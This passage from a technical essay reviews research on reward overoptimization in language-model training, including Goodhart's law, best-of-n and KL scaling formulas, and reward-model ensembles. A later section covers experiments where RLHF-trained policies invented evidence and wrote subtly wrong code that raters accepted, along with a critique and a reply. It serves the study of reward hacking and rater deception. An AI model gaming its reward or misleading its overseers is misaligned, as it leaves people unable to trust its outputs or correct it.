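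If the error is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, the excellent answer is about 400 times as likely to score 2 and about 22,000 times as likely to score 3, so higher scores are stronger evidence of quality. If the error is exponential with a mean of 0.5, the ratio is 7.4 at every score above 1, so higher scores beyond that point add no further evidence. If the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential, the ratio shrinks as the score rises. With a tail that falls as the inverse square, the excellent answer is 8 times as likely to score 2, 1.4 times as likely to score 10, and only 1.03 times as likely to score 100. A score of 100 is then strong evidence of a large scoring error and almost no evidence of the answer's quality.

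Gui and colleagues prove the corresponding results for best-of-n when quality has an upper limit and error is independent of it. As n grows, the winner's quality approaches the maximum if error is normal, levels off if error is Laplace (a two-sided exponential), and eventually falls back to the average for a random answer if error is heavy-tailed. Their simulations went up to n = 512 and used Student-t errors, whose tails get heavier as the degrees-of-freedom parameter decreases. Quality fell within that range in every setting with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom. With 30, it was still rising at n = 512, although the theory implies that it must fall later. Finding no decline up to some n is therefore weak evidence that quality won't decline at larger n.

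*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes weak and strong versions of Goodhart's law by the correlation between the measure and the goal among only the highest-scoring options. The law is weak when that correlation approaches zero, so that more selection is useless, and strong when it turns negative, so that more selection does harm. In a weak case, where quality is uniform between 0 and 1 and error is exponential with an average of 0.5, selecting for higher and higher scores never raises average quality above about 0.66, compared with 0.5 for a random answer. A power-law error with a thicker tail than the goal produces a strong case.

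Normal error is also weak by this definition, which is misleading because the average quality of the top answers still rises as selection gets stricter. In the running example, score and quality have a correlation of 0.89 over all answers but only 0.53 among the top 1 percent. The top answers are all good, so random error accounts for much of the remaining difference in their scores.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) separates this case from the others by also tracking the goal itself. It defines Goodhart's law as benign when the correlation disappears but the goal still approaches its maximum, weak when the goal stalls below its maximum, and strong when the goal falls to its minimum. The return to average that Gui and colleagues describe is therefore strong under the 2024 definition and weak under the 2025 one. Because a poor correlation among the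 winners can be benign, developers should plot average quality as selection gets stricter.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) states that optimization stays useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error, and gets worse as the error's tail becomes heavier than the goal's. For cases where the error's tail is heavier, El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough rule that the fraction selected should be at least √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between measure and goal. At a correlation of 0.9, that is nearly half, barely stricter than choosing the better of two answers. Safely selecting the top 1 percent would take a correlation of 0.99995.

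The KL penalty gives no guarantee against heavy tails. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if a reward has a heavy tail, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL distance, with no more real quality than the starting policy. For example, if the probability of scoring above t falls as 1/t², a policy can behave normally except that one answer in 10,000 scores above 10,000. This raises its average score by about a point or more at a KL distance of around 0.0008, compared with 1.8 for best-of-16.

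Best-of-n is partly protected, because it can't make any answer more than n times as likely as before. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-n avoids the severe version of this failure for a broad class of rewards, including some heavy-tailed ones. The score can't grow without limit as it can under a KL penalty, but quality can still fall back to average, as it did in the simulations.

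Human raters who mark on a scale from one to seven can't be wrong by more than six points, so heavy tails are mainly a worry about reward models, whose scores usually have no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both, and used the stronger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 chatbot answers. The scores for the chatbot answers looked roughly normal, but Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence they found 1 percent of the time would gain only 0.026 in average reward, at a KL divergence of 13.35. This suggests light-tailed error, although a better search might find sequences that Starling overrates more.

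### When errors depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues also prove that quality can rise without limit as the KL penalty weakens if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality. But Gao and colleagues found that quality fell as optimization continued. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of quality.

Dependence can do damage even when everything is normal. If C is the covariance between quality and error, the slope becomes

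(Var(X) + C) / (Var(X) + Var(Z) + 2C).

With quality variance 1, error variance 4 and C = −1.5, the slope is −0.25, so each extra point of score predicts a quarter of a point less quality. This can happen when raters make large errors that mostly favor bad answers, as they might with confident medical advice they can't check. Majka and El-Mhamdi rule this case out by assuming that quality varies more than error, and they find that Goodhart's law is then benign even when quality and error are dependent. For heavy-tailed error, they construct a case of strong Goodhart's law, in which worse answers tend to get larger errors and harder selection drives quality toward its minimum.

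Selecting harder for rater scores can stop improving quality even when rater errors are unbiased. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a standard normal distribution and raters judge perfectly except on middling answers, with quality between −1 and 1, where their error has mean zero and variance 4. Very high scores then come almost entirely from middling answers with large positive errors, because extraordinary answers are much rarer than large errors. They state that the average quality of the highest-scoring answers tends to 0 as selection gets stronger. It actually tends to 1, because the best middling answers need the smallest errors to reach a high score, but in either case it stops rising.

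Gui and colleagues treat the general case, in which the error is normal but its size depends on quality. As n grows, best-of-n settles at whatever level of quality raters judge most erratically. If that level is below average, heavy selection does worse than picking at random. Quality clearly fell in four of six simulations where the worst answers had the noisiest scores. In one of those four, the proxy still ranked pairs of answers correctly 83 percent of the time. Selection alone can thus produce the outcome that Manheim's imagined opponent causes on purpose.

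A developer can cheaply check whether raters disagree more about bad answers than good ones by having several raters score the same answers. If they do, the regressional formula's estimate is far too optimistic.

### What experiments with reward models found

An experiment in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) shows how hard it is to predict which case applies. The team, which is not the one that studied U-Sophistry, trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, randomly flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. Each model in turn served as the "golden" model, whose scores counted as the truth in place of human judgments, while the others served as proxies.

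If a proxy's only error were independent normal noise, its accuracy at picking the better of two answers would determine its slope. Wen, Lou and colleagues worked out the relationship numerically. For normal variables, the slope is sin²(π(a − 1/2)), where a is the accuracy. A proxy that is right 75 percent of the time has a slope of 0.5, and one right 85 percent of the time has a slope of about 0.79.

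Not all best-of-n results fit this curve. When the golden model was trained on clean labels, the golden score hardly dropped as selection got stronger, which Wen, Lou and colleagues took to mean that regressional Goodhart dominated. When the golden model was trained with 15 percent of its labels flipped, the score clearly declined for nearly all the proxies, including some with similar accuracy. The flips were random, but the errors a reward model learns from them are fixed features of that model. The first result is consistent with random error but doesn't prove it, because a small exploit could be present and not yet large enough to reverse the trend.

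Gui and colleagues tested reward models on answers that a program could mark right or wrong, so the ground truth didn't depend on another model's judgment. They examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per prompt. Failures at the top of the score range were rare, and all of them were in code generation. This is encouraging for light selection on checkable tasks, but 32 answers is a small pool, and raters' weaknesses matter least on tasks that a program can mark.

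In a separate test with 256 answers to each mathematics problem, accuracy clearly declined when one reward model was given the answers without the questions. It peaked at n = 4 and was about 6 percentage points lower at n = 256. When the questions were included, none of the four reward models showed a statistically supported decline.

### Averaging reward models

Developers can average reward models as they average raters, and the benefit likewise depends on how much of the error is individual rather than shared. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) built groups of five reward models. In some groups, the members started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. In others, each member also had its own pretraining run.

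Individual reward models made many errors. Two with different pretraining runs disagreed about the best of sixteen answers more than half the time, on both summaries and chatbot replies. In one test, a larger reward model compared summaries picked by best-of-n with summaries from the untuned policy. The best-of-n summaries won 85.3 percent of the time when a single reward model picked them, 87.3 percent with five that shared pretraining, and 90 percent with five that didn't, because more varied models cancelled more error.

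Averaging did not reduce the errors that all five shared. After reinforcement learning against the average, about half of the chatbot's replies were lists, compared with roughly 8 percent of those in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter, with fewer numbers, because a summary that makes few claims contains few mistakes. People can patch exploits like these because they can identify them.

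Coste and colleagues got more optimistic results when they treated a 7-billion-parameter reward model's scores as true quality and flipped 25 percent of the training labels. Quality still eventually fell when best-of-n used the average of five reward models trained on those labels, but not when it used the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Independent light-tailed noise can't explain this, because quality would then have kept rising even with one model. One explanation is that a single model sometimes overrates an answer enormously. If one model overrates an answer by 10 points, the average of five rises by 2, but the minimum still can't exceed the lowest of the other four scores.

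Coste and colleagues describe the problem as practically eliminated for best-of-n, while Eisenstein and colleagues found that it persisted. The results probably differ because Coste's labels came from another reward model, with some flipped at random, while Eisenstein's labels for the chatbot replies and the longer summaries came from people. If human raters slightly prefer lists or long summaries, every reward model in the group learns that preference, and even the lowest of the models' scores is too high.

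Methods that use less computation may make this worse. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes a design that reduces computation by having several scoring heads share one underlying model. Sharing the model also gives the heads more errors in common. A developer who recruits human raters faces a similar choice between adding more raters like the first ones and finding an expert with more time. Ten more people with the same instructions and the same five minutes per answer will mostly repeat the first ten's mistakes, but a pension lawyer with a whole afternoon may catch errors that all twenty missed.

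## Finding where further optimization lowers real quality

Overoptimization is the stage at which true quality falls while the score keeps rising. Developers find where it begins by optimizing the policy further and measuring true quality along the way. They also want to know how far new labels can postpone it.

Gao and colleagues, whose measurement most later work builds on, used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model. Gold scores are scaled so that the starting policy averages zero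 and one unit is one standard deviation.

These labels contain no random rater error, because the gold model gives the same answer the same score every time. Any gap between proxy and gold therefore comes from what the proxy failed to learn.

### Two curves with a peak

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score R against d, the square root of the KL distance, and found a simple formula for each method. For best-of-n it is

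R = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it is

R = d(α − β log d),

where log is the natural logarithm and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Both curves start at zero, climb to a peak and then decline.

Calculus gives the location of each peak. The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at d = α/2β, where the score is α²/4β. The slope of the reinforcement-learning curve is α − β log d − β. It reaches zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

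d = e^(α/β − 1).

Putting that value of log d into the formula leaves β inside the brackets, so the peak score is βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.72, a KL distance of about 7.4, and the score there is 1.36.

Going past the peak is riskier in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n sampling. The best-of-n gain disappears at twice the peak value of d, the square root of KL distance, but KL distance grows only with the logarithm of n. If quality peaked at a thousand samples, it would take about 50 billion to lose the whole gain. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, KL distance grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. By the formula, a run about 2.7 times as long as the best one ends with no gain.

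Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the result when they ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, a KL distance of about 10. The reinforcement-learning formula has a known flaw: its slope is infinite at d = 0. Versions without this flaw either extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant. The reinforcement-learning formula is better treated as a good description of the measured range than as an explanation.

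Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL distance than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other. They also found that the KL penalty, the usual safeguard, only made runs stop earlier. At any given KL distance, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, although they warn that this may depend on their training settings. Developers who use the penalty therefore still have to find the KL distance at which the gold score peaks.

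### What α and β stand for

Gao and colleagues link α to regressional Goodhart effects and β mostly to extremal ones. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d. If it rises by 1.2 per unit of distance and α is 1, the regressional loss is 0.2 per unit. The β term grows faster than d because the policy is moving toward answers unlike any that the reward model learned from. Gao and colleagues expect this term to explain why quality falls, since their noise formula rules out a fall from regressional loss alone.

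Larger proxies had a smaller β, as expected if larger models cope better with unfamiliar answers. But in reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with proxy size. If α reflects noise, it should have fallen, because a larger and more accurate proxy should contain less noise.

The reinforcement-learning formula also has a problem with units. Because log 1 is zero, α is the score at d = 1, and where d equals 1 depends on the unit of KL distance. If the example above measures KL distance in bits instead of the usual natural units, the curve stays the same, but the regressional loss drops from 0.2 to about 0.11 per original unit of distance, and the rest moves into the β term. In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial slope in any unit, so its interpretation is more secure.

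Gao and colleagues expect causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in their curves, so the loss in α may come partly from exploits that a developer could patch, rather than from luck alone.

### What fresh labels can fix

Developers rarely train against one frozen reward model. They collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for k such rounds, assuming that α and β stay the same and that distances add up from round to round. If the rounds cover a total distance d, each covers d/k and earns

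(d/k)(α − β log(d/k)).

Adding up k of these gives

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Optimizing over k rounds gains βd log k compared with a single round over the same distance d. The α term doesn't change, so the regressional loss remains. New labels correct extremal error by training the reward model on the kinds of answers the policy has started to write.

The peak moves out to k times its old distance, and its height is still βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the formula gives these peaks:

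| Rounds of labels | Total distance d | KL distance | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 5.44 | 30 | 2.72 |
| 4 | 10.9 | 118 | 5.44 |
| 16 | 43.5 | 1,890 | 21.7 |

The last row can't be right, since no answer is 22 standard deviations better than average. The sixteenth round helps as much as the first under the formula. The formula also fails when a round covers a distance below 1, because the logarithm turns negative and the β term becomes a gain instead of a loss. The predicted score would then grow without limit as more tiny rounds were added. Gao and colleagues say that the result can hold only up to some maximum k, which they did not determine.

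*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy and much smaller reward models. In the first round, the true score collapsed at a KL distance of about 200 and went below zero. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at large distances. The best method pooled the labels from every round and restarted the policy from its original checkpoint each time. Improvements shrank after the third round, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth with every method.

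So fresh labels help a lot, but less each time. The formula also assumes that each round continues from the previous policy, which was the weaker choice in practice. One policy trained this way overoptimized in the second round and never recovered, with an average true score at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues trained for a fixed 6,000 steps, while the formula's best case stops every round at its peak, so this isn't quite a fair test of the formula, but it does show the harm of missing the peak. They attribute the failure partly to a loss of variety in the policy's answers, and better labels can't do much for a policy that keeps writing nearly the same thing.

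### How many labels a longer run needs

Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance and that more data helped after that, but they had no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL distance of K, no policy can improve on its starting point by more than

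σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. When K is the smaller term, the policy hasn't yet searched far enough to use up what the labels can tell it. When the logarithm is smaller, the labels have nothing more to offer, and further optimization is wasted or harmful.

This is an upper limit on quality, and the theory doesn't itself predict a decline. The proof that a policy can get near the limit uses the best possible estimate of quality given the labels as its proxy. Optimizing such an estimate can stop improving quality, but it can't lower quality on average. The declines seen in experiments therefore reflect the difference between ideal inference from the labels and what a trained neural network learns from them.

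The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. For each number of comparisons, M, Aouad and colleagues found the highest true score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers. This peak rose in line with √(log M), which explained between 95 and 99 percent of the variation, even when random noise changed a third of the labels. M and √M fit much worse. For the smallest proxy, log M fit about as well as √(log M), so the square root is less certain than the logarithm.

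Adding comparisons extends the safe KL distance slowly, because that distance grows with log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Each extra unit takes about 2.7 times as many comparisons, and going from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) only from about 2.5 to 3.6. In the result for k rounds, by contrast, four times the labels raise the peak fourfold. The results differ because Aouad and colleagues assume that all the comparisons are chosen in advance, while Gao's rounds collect them on the current policy's outputs. Wolf's shrinking gains look more like a logarithm than a straight line, though four rounds are too few to be sure.

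### Whether quality always turns down

Quality can also peak and then fall without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the policy directly from the comparisons. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO and two related methods to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged how often the models' summaries beat those in the original dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL distance grew. When the KL constraint was loose, most runs peaked a quarter of the way through one pass over the data. The largest model trained with IPO, one of the related methods, showed little or no decline.

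Gao's reinforcement-learning formula fit these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL distance. But a quadratic in d, which is the best-of-n formula plus a constant, fit about equally well. The data therefore support a curve with a peak but aren't enough to tell which formula describes it.

Many developers now replace the reward model with a rubric, a list of criteria that an AI judge checks for each answer. Real quality can still peak and then fall during training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the same answers to a separate set of questions. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31 percent near step 240 and then slipped, while GPT-4o mini's score kept rising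 to 72 percent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. A fixed bias in the stronger judge would shift its whole curve up or down, so it could not explain these declines. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this reasoning fails if the judge's errors change as the policy does.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the pattern "remarkably consistent" across methods and model sizes. It looks less universal outside language models. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues built thousands of small artificial environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross. They made proxies by mixing the true reward with a second random reward in varying proportions, then optimized each proxy harder and harder. The true reward fell at some point in 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases. That figure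 applies to their mix of environments and does not estimate the rate for chatbots, but it shows that a flawed proxy can often be optimized heavily without lowering the true reward.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the falls with geometry. The ways an agent can spend its time are limited, so the set of possible behaviors has walls. Suppose the developer wants the agent to go northeast, but the proxy rewards it for going east. Walking east serves both until the agent hits a wall that runs mostly south and slightly east. Following the wall still earns a little proxy reward, but takes the agent away from where the developer wanted it.

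The same could happen to a chatbot with a 300-word limit. While its answers contain filler, replacing the filler with a mix of facts and flattery improves both the score and the quality. Once the filler is gone, any further flattery has to replace facts, so quality falls, even though the reward model's error was present from the start.

As n grows in best-of-n, true quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*). It can rise throughout even when the proxy is badly calibrated. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant.

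Whether further optimization lowers real quality depends on how quality changes near the top of the proxy's ranking. Suppose an answer that scores higher than a fraction u of all answers has an average quality of u − 0.5u^50. The proxy ranks answers well except in the top few percent, where it increasingly overrates them. A random answer has an average quality of 0.49. Choosing the proxy's favorite of eleven answers raises the average to its peak of 0.83, but choosing its favorite of a thousand gives only 0.52. Testing this proxy on ordinary answers would hardly reveal the problem.

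Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, quality under best-of-n can change direction at most once, so a decline never reverses. This is too broad. If the example also gives very rare answers a real advantage, adding 0.5u^50,000 to the quality, the best of eleven still averages 0.83 and the best of a thousand 0.53, but the best of a million averages 0.98. The theorem does hold if average quality changes direction at most once as the proxy's ranking rises. Developers can't assume that condition is met, though few will ever draw a million answers.

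The calculation leads to an inexpensive test. A developer can draw a few thousand answers to each of a set of prompts, rank them by proxy score, and ask specialists to judge a sample from different ranks, sampling most heavily near the top. From those judgments, the developer can calculate the expected quality of best-of-n selection for every n up to the size of the pool. Khalaf and colleagues give an algorithm for finding the best n from such data. The test covers only selection, because reinforcement learning can produce answers that the starting policy would almost never write.

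Standard accuracy tests can help a developer choose which reward model to try first, but they don't show when to stop optimizing. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would hold up equally well under optimization, and they found weak evidence for this. Among the reward models that Wen, Lou and colleagues trained on partly flipped labels, the rank correlation between accuracy and the final result was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning.

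### Whether the fall is real to people

Gao and colleagues say their experiment doesn't cover adversarial Goodhart, because their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy on purpose. They warn that their formulas may break down for models that are. They also say that an experiment with a gold model can't measure the gap between the raters' judgments and the correct ones. Their example of this gap is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

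In one of their samples, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten answers, the proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. From 30,000, it picked an earnest definition of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55. The experiment therefore counted the pothole answer as an improvement, even though "A sponge" is the riddle's usual answer.

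Quality also falls when humans, rather than gold models, judge the outputs. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) optimized summaries against a reward model at a range of KL penalties and measured people's preferences. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with what people preferred. The reward model had predicted a rater's choice nearly as well as another rater would have, which again shows that accuracy on ordinary outputs reveals little about accuracy on heavily optimized ones.

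*AlpacaFarm* (2023) compares human raters with AI models that simulate them. With both, win rates rose and then fell with further optimization, but the simulation reproduced this pattern only when its raters were inconsistent. The fall was strongest with 13 different simulated raters and added label noise, though noise alone also seemed to cause it. The researchers suggest that human inconsistency degrades the reward model and so makes overoptimization worse. Gao also found a fall with noiseless labels, so noise isn't required. But random rater error can do more harm than its regressional effect alone, since some of it becomes fixed errors in the reward model.

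Human raters can also misjudge where real quality peaks. Suppose a policy's answers become less accurate after step 200 but more persuasive until step 400. Raters with five minutes per answer might report steady improvement until step 400, and a developer who trusted them would stop 200 steps too late. If persuasiveness kept growing faster than accuracy declined, the raters' scores would never fall.

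## Testing whether the raters themselves are being fooled

To find out whether a policy is fooling its raters, a developer needs questions whose answers have already been checked more carefully than the raters will check them, for example with thorough program tests or by a panel of readers with no time limit. The raters judge the policy's outputs from before and after training without seeing those answers or knowing which outputs came first, and the developer compares their verdicts with the known answers.

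### What to measure

The sign that raters are being fooled is that approval, the share of answers they accept, rises while correctness, the share of answers that are right, stays flat. Suppose a policy gets 50 of 100 questions right both before and after training. Before training, raters accept 40 of the 50 right answers and 20 of the 50 wrong ones, so approval is 60 percent. After training, they accept 40 of the right answers and 33 of the wrong ones, so approval is 73 percent. A developer who looked only at approval would report a 13-point improvement, but the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept, has risen from 40 to 66 percent.

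The approval rate can also match the correctness rate by accident, because the gap between them is the share of answers wrongly accepted minus the share wrongly rejected. If raters judge 100 answers, accepting 20 wrong ones and rejecting 20 right ones, the two rates are equal even though 40 of the verdicts are wrong. The developer therefore also needs the raters' overall error rate.

The false-positive rate is easy to misread, because training changes which answers are wrong. If a policy stops making easy mistakes, its remaining wrong answers are on harder questions, where raters miss more errors. The rate then rises even if the policy has not learned to mislead raters. Wen and colleagues reduced this problem by computing the rate only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

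### Raters against known answers

Wen and colleagues ran this test on two tasks and presented the results at the 2025 ICLR machine learning conference. The first task used QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset with passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Groups of three to five readers with no time limit had determined the right answers. The policy had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and write an argument for its choice. Raters could read the passage and had three minutes to decide. The second task used APPS, a dataset of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. Raters had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

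These raters were better than those who produce most training data. The 35 readers were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and the 10 programmers were students experienced in Python. Wen and colleagues started with 45 readers and 20 programmers and dropped those who did badly or carelessly in a practice round. Raters earned more for correct verdicts, and none saw the same question twice.

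Both policies had 7 billion parameters. On QuALITY, Wen and colleagues trained against two reward models in turn. One was specific to the task and had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments. The other was a general one that had learned from votes on a public chatbot leaderboard. On APPS, the reward was a pass on the two simplest tests for each problem. Raters then judged answers to 250 questions per task. Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups, but the raters' verdicts changed a good deal:

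| Setup | Change in approval | Rater error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The headline figures, 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS, are percentage-point increases in how often raters accepted wrong answers. The relative increase was about 60 percent on each task. With the task-specific reward model, raters ended up wrong 58.5 percent of the time on a question with two possible answers, which is worse than chance.

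The table also shows which rater errors became more common. Because correctness stayed nearly flat, the change in approval is roughly the extra wrong answers accepted minus the extra right answers rejected, and the change in the error rate is their sum. On APPS, almost all the additional errors were wrong programs that raters accepted, about 14 per 100 answers. With the task-specific reward model on QuALITY, raters accepted about 11 more wrong answers per 100 and also rejected about 5 more right ones. In that setup, training made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart, rather than just making raters more generous.

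The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Most of the sample was 200 questions that both versions of the policy got right or both got wrong, split about evenly, so each false-positive rate rests on about 100 questions. With one verdict per answer, a 24-point rise has a margin of error of about 13 points. But the error rate rose for 71 percent of raters with the task-specific reward model, 76 percent with the general one and 90 percent on APPS. Less effort doesn't explain the rise. The readers used their full three minutes for both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's code (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

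Wen and colleagues read the raters' explanations to see what had changed. Both the trained and untrained reading policies invented evidence, but the untrained policy's evidence was sometimes nonsense or supported the wrong option. The trained policy invented relevant evidence and argued consistently for one side. On APPS, wrong programs from the untrained policy usually failed the first test a rater wrote, while those from the trained policy could pass them all. The trained policy's code also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters gave up on reading it and relied on their tests. In one case, a rater found a missing condition in the untrained policy's program by reading it. The trained policy's program passed all three tests the rater wrote, even though it passed only 32.6 percent of the full set, compared with 58.1 percent for the untrained policy's program.

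A control experiment supports the view that the original rewards raised the false-positive rate. When Wen and colleagues trained the policies on the known answers instead, correctness rose and the false-positive rate rose much less. On QuALITY, the resulting policy's explanations were generally unconvincing, and raters often marked themselves unsure.

Finding misleading answers without human raters would be much cheaper, so Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. On a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, a similar probe ranked bad programs above good ones 99.3 percent of the time. On the policy trained with RLHF, the probe did little better than chance, so it can't yet replace the human test. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) treats such a result as evidence that the probe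 didn't transfer between tasks, not that the model contains no signal.

### Faults in the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll wanted to build on these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they describe re-running the published code on QuALITY with the general reward model. As in the original, the reward rose during training and accuracy fell slightly. Then they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter about 98 percent of the time, with some runs nearly always answering A and others nearly always B. Even the published starting model, before any RLHF, answered B 88.5 percent of the time.

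The explanation was in the code, which cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before showing it to the policy. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the question. It judged that 88.6 percent of those in the training set and 86.4 percent of those in the validation set did not. GPT-4o seems a fair judge of this, since with the full story it picked the right answer 95 and 92 percent of the time in the two sets respectively.

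The reward model had even less information than the policy. It scored each argument from the question, the two options and the argument itself, without seeing any of the story. The policy usually couldn't know the right answer, and the reward model couldn't reward it for being right. The policy lost nothing by choosing the same letter every time, because that letter was right about half the time anyway. It could raise its score only by arguing better.

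Chandna and colleagues then gave the policy and the reward model the full story and replaced Llama 2, the original base model, with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts. They also rewrote the prompts so that the policy reasoned before answering and the reward model could tell which quotations matched the story word for word. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent as the reward rose. In the original setup, it had gone from about 52 to about 50 percent.

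To see which change mattered, they again left out part of the story but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the improvement came from including the full story. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the fall in the original depended on the older model or the older prompts, which they didn't test separately. I suspect the marked quotations played some part, because they expose the kind of invented evidence that had persuaded raters.

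The programming experiment had milder versions of the same fault. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have rewarded dense programs that are hard to read. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on APPS, and they did not re-run the experiment.

In their re-examination, they did not repeat the human study, and they re-ran only one of the three setups, partly because each run took eight high-end processors about three days. They argue that a policy has to exploit the reward model before it can exploit people, so removing the first exploit should remove the second. That is plausible but not settled, because the false-positive rate can rise along with accuracy. A policy that is right 72 percent of the time still gives wrong answers, and nobody has measured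 whether raters accept them more often than before.

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They also accept that this has happened in deployed products trained on feedback from end users, which they distinguish from feedback from paid annotators. But they object that an experiment with these faults provides little evidence of how often the incentive takes effect in ordinary RLHF.

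### The reply and the value of informed raters

Chandna and colleagues published the original team's reply alongside their criticism. In it, the team describes the experiment as a model organism, a simplified case built to study a problem, and the flaws in the reward models as part of the design. The reward model wasn't shown the story because people with limited time can't check a long text against every answer. Shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and many companies lack the computing power to avoid them. Nobody prompted the policy to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so, and the team still considers the resulting deception unintended, though it grants that intention is a matter of degree.

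The point about hurried people has some merit. At 250 words a minute, a rater reads about 750 words in three minutes, perhaps a fifth of one of these passages. The raters had the full passage but not enough time to read it, and a reward model that isn't given the story is a more extreme case of the same problem.

The reply is less convincing about the policy. A hurried rater is a reason to withhold the story from the judge, but not from the model that has to answer. A company whose chatbot answers questions about a pension scheme would give it the scheme's rules. The original paper also called its pipeline standard without mentioning either restriction. The experiment still supports a narrower result, that when neither the policy nor the reward model has the facts, training can make wrong answers more convincing to people with a few minutes to judge them. The programming result holds up better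 because its reward resembled what the raters did.

The dispute matters because the raters' information determines what training pays for. Suppose raters check the facts properly for a share q of answers and accept only the right ones. They accept the rest with probability s, which depends on how convincing an answer looks and not on whether it is right. If a share a of the policy's answers are right, then

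approval = q·a + (1 − q)·s.

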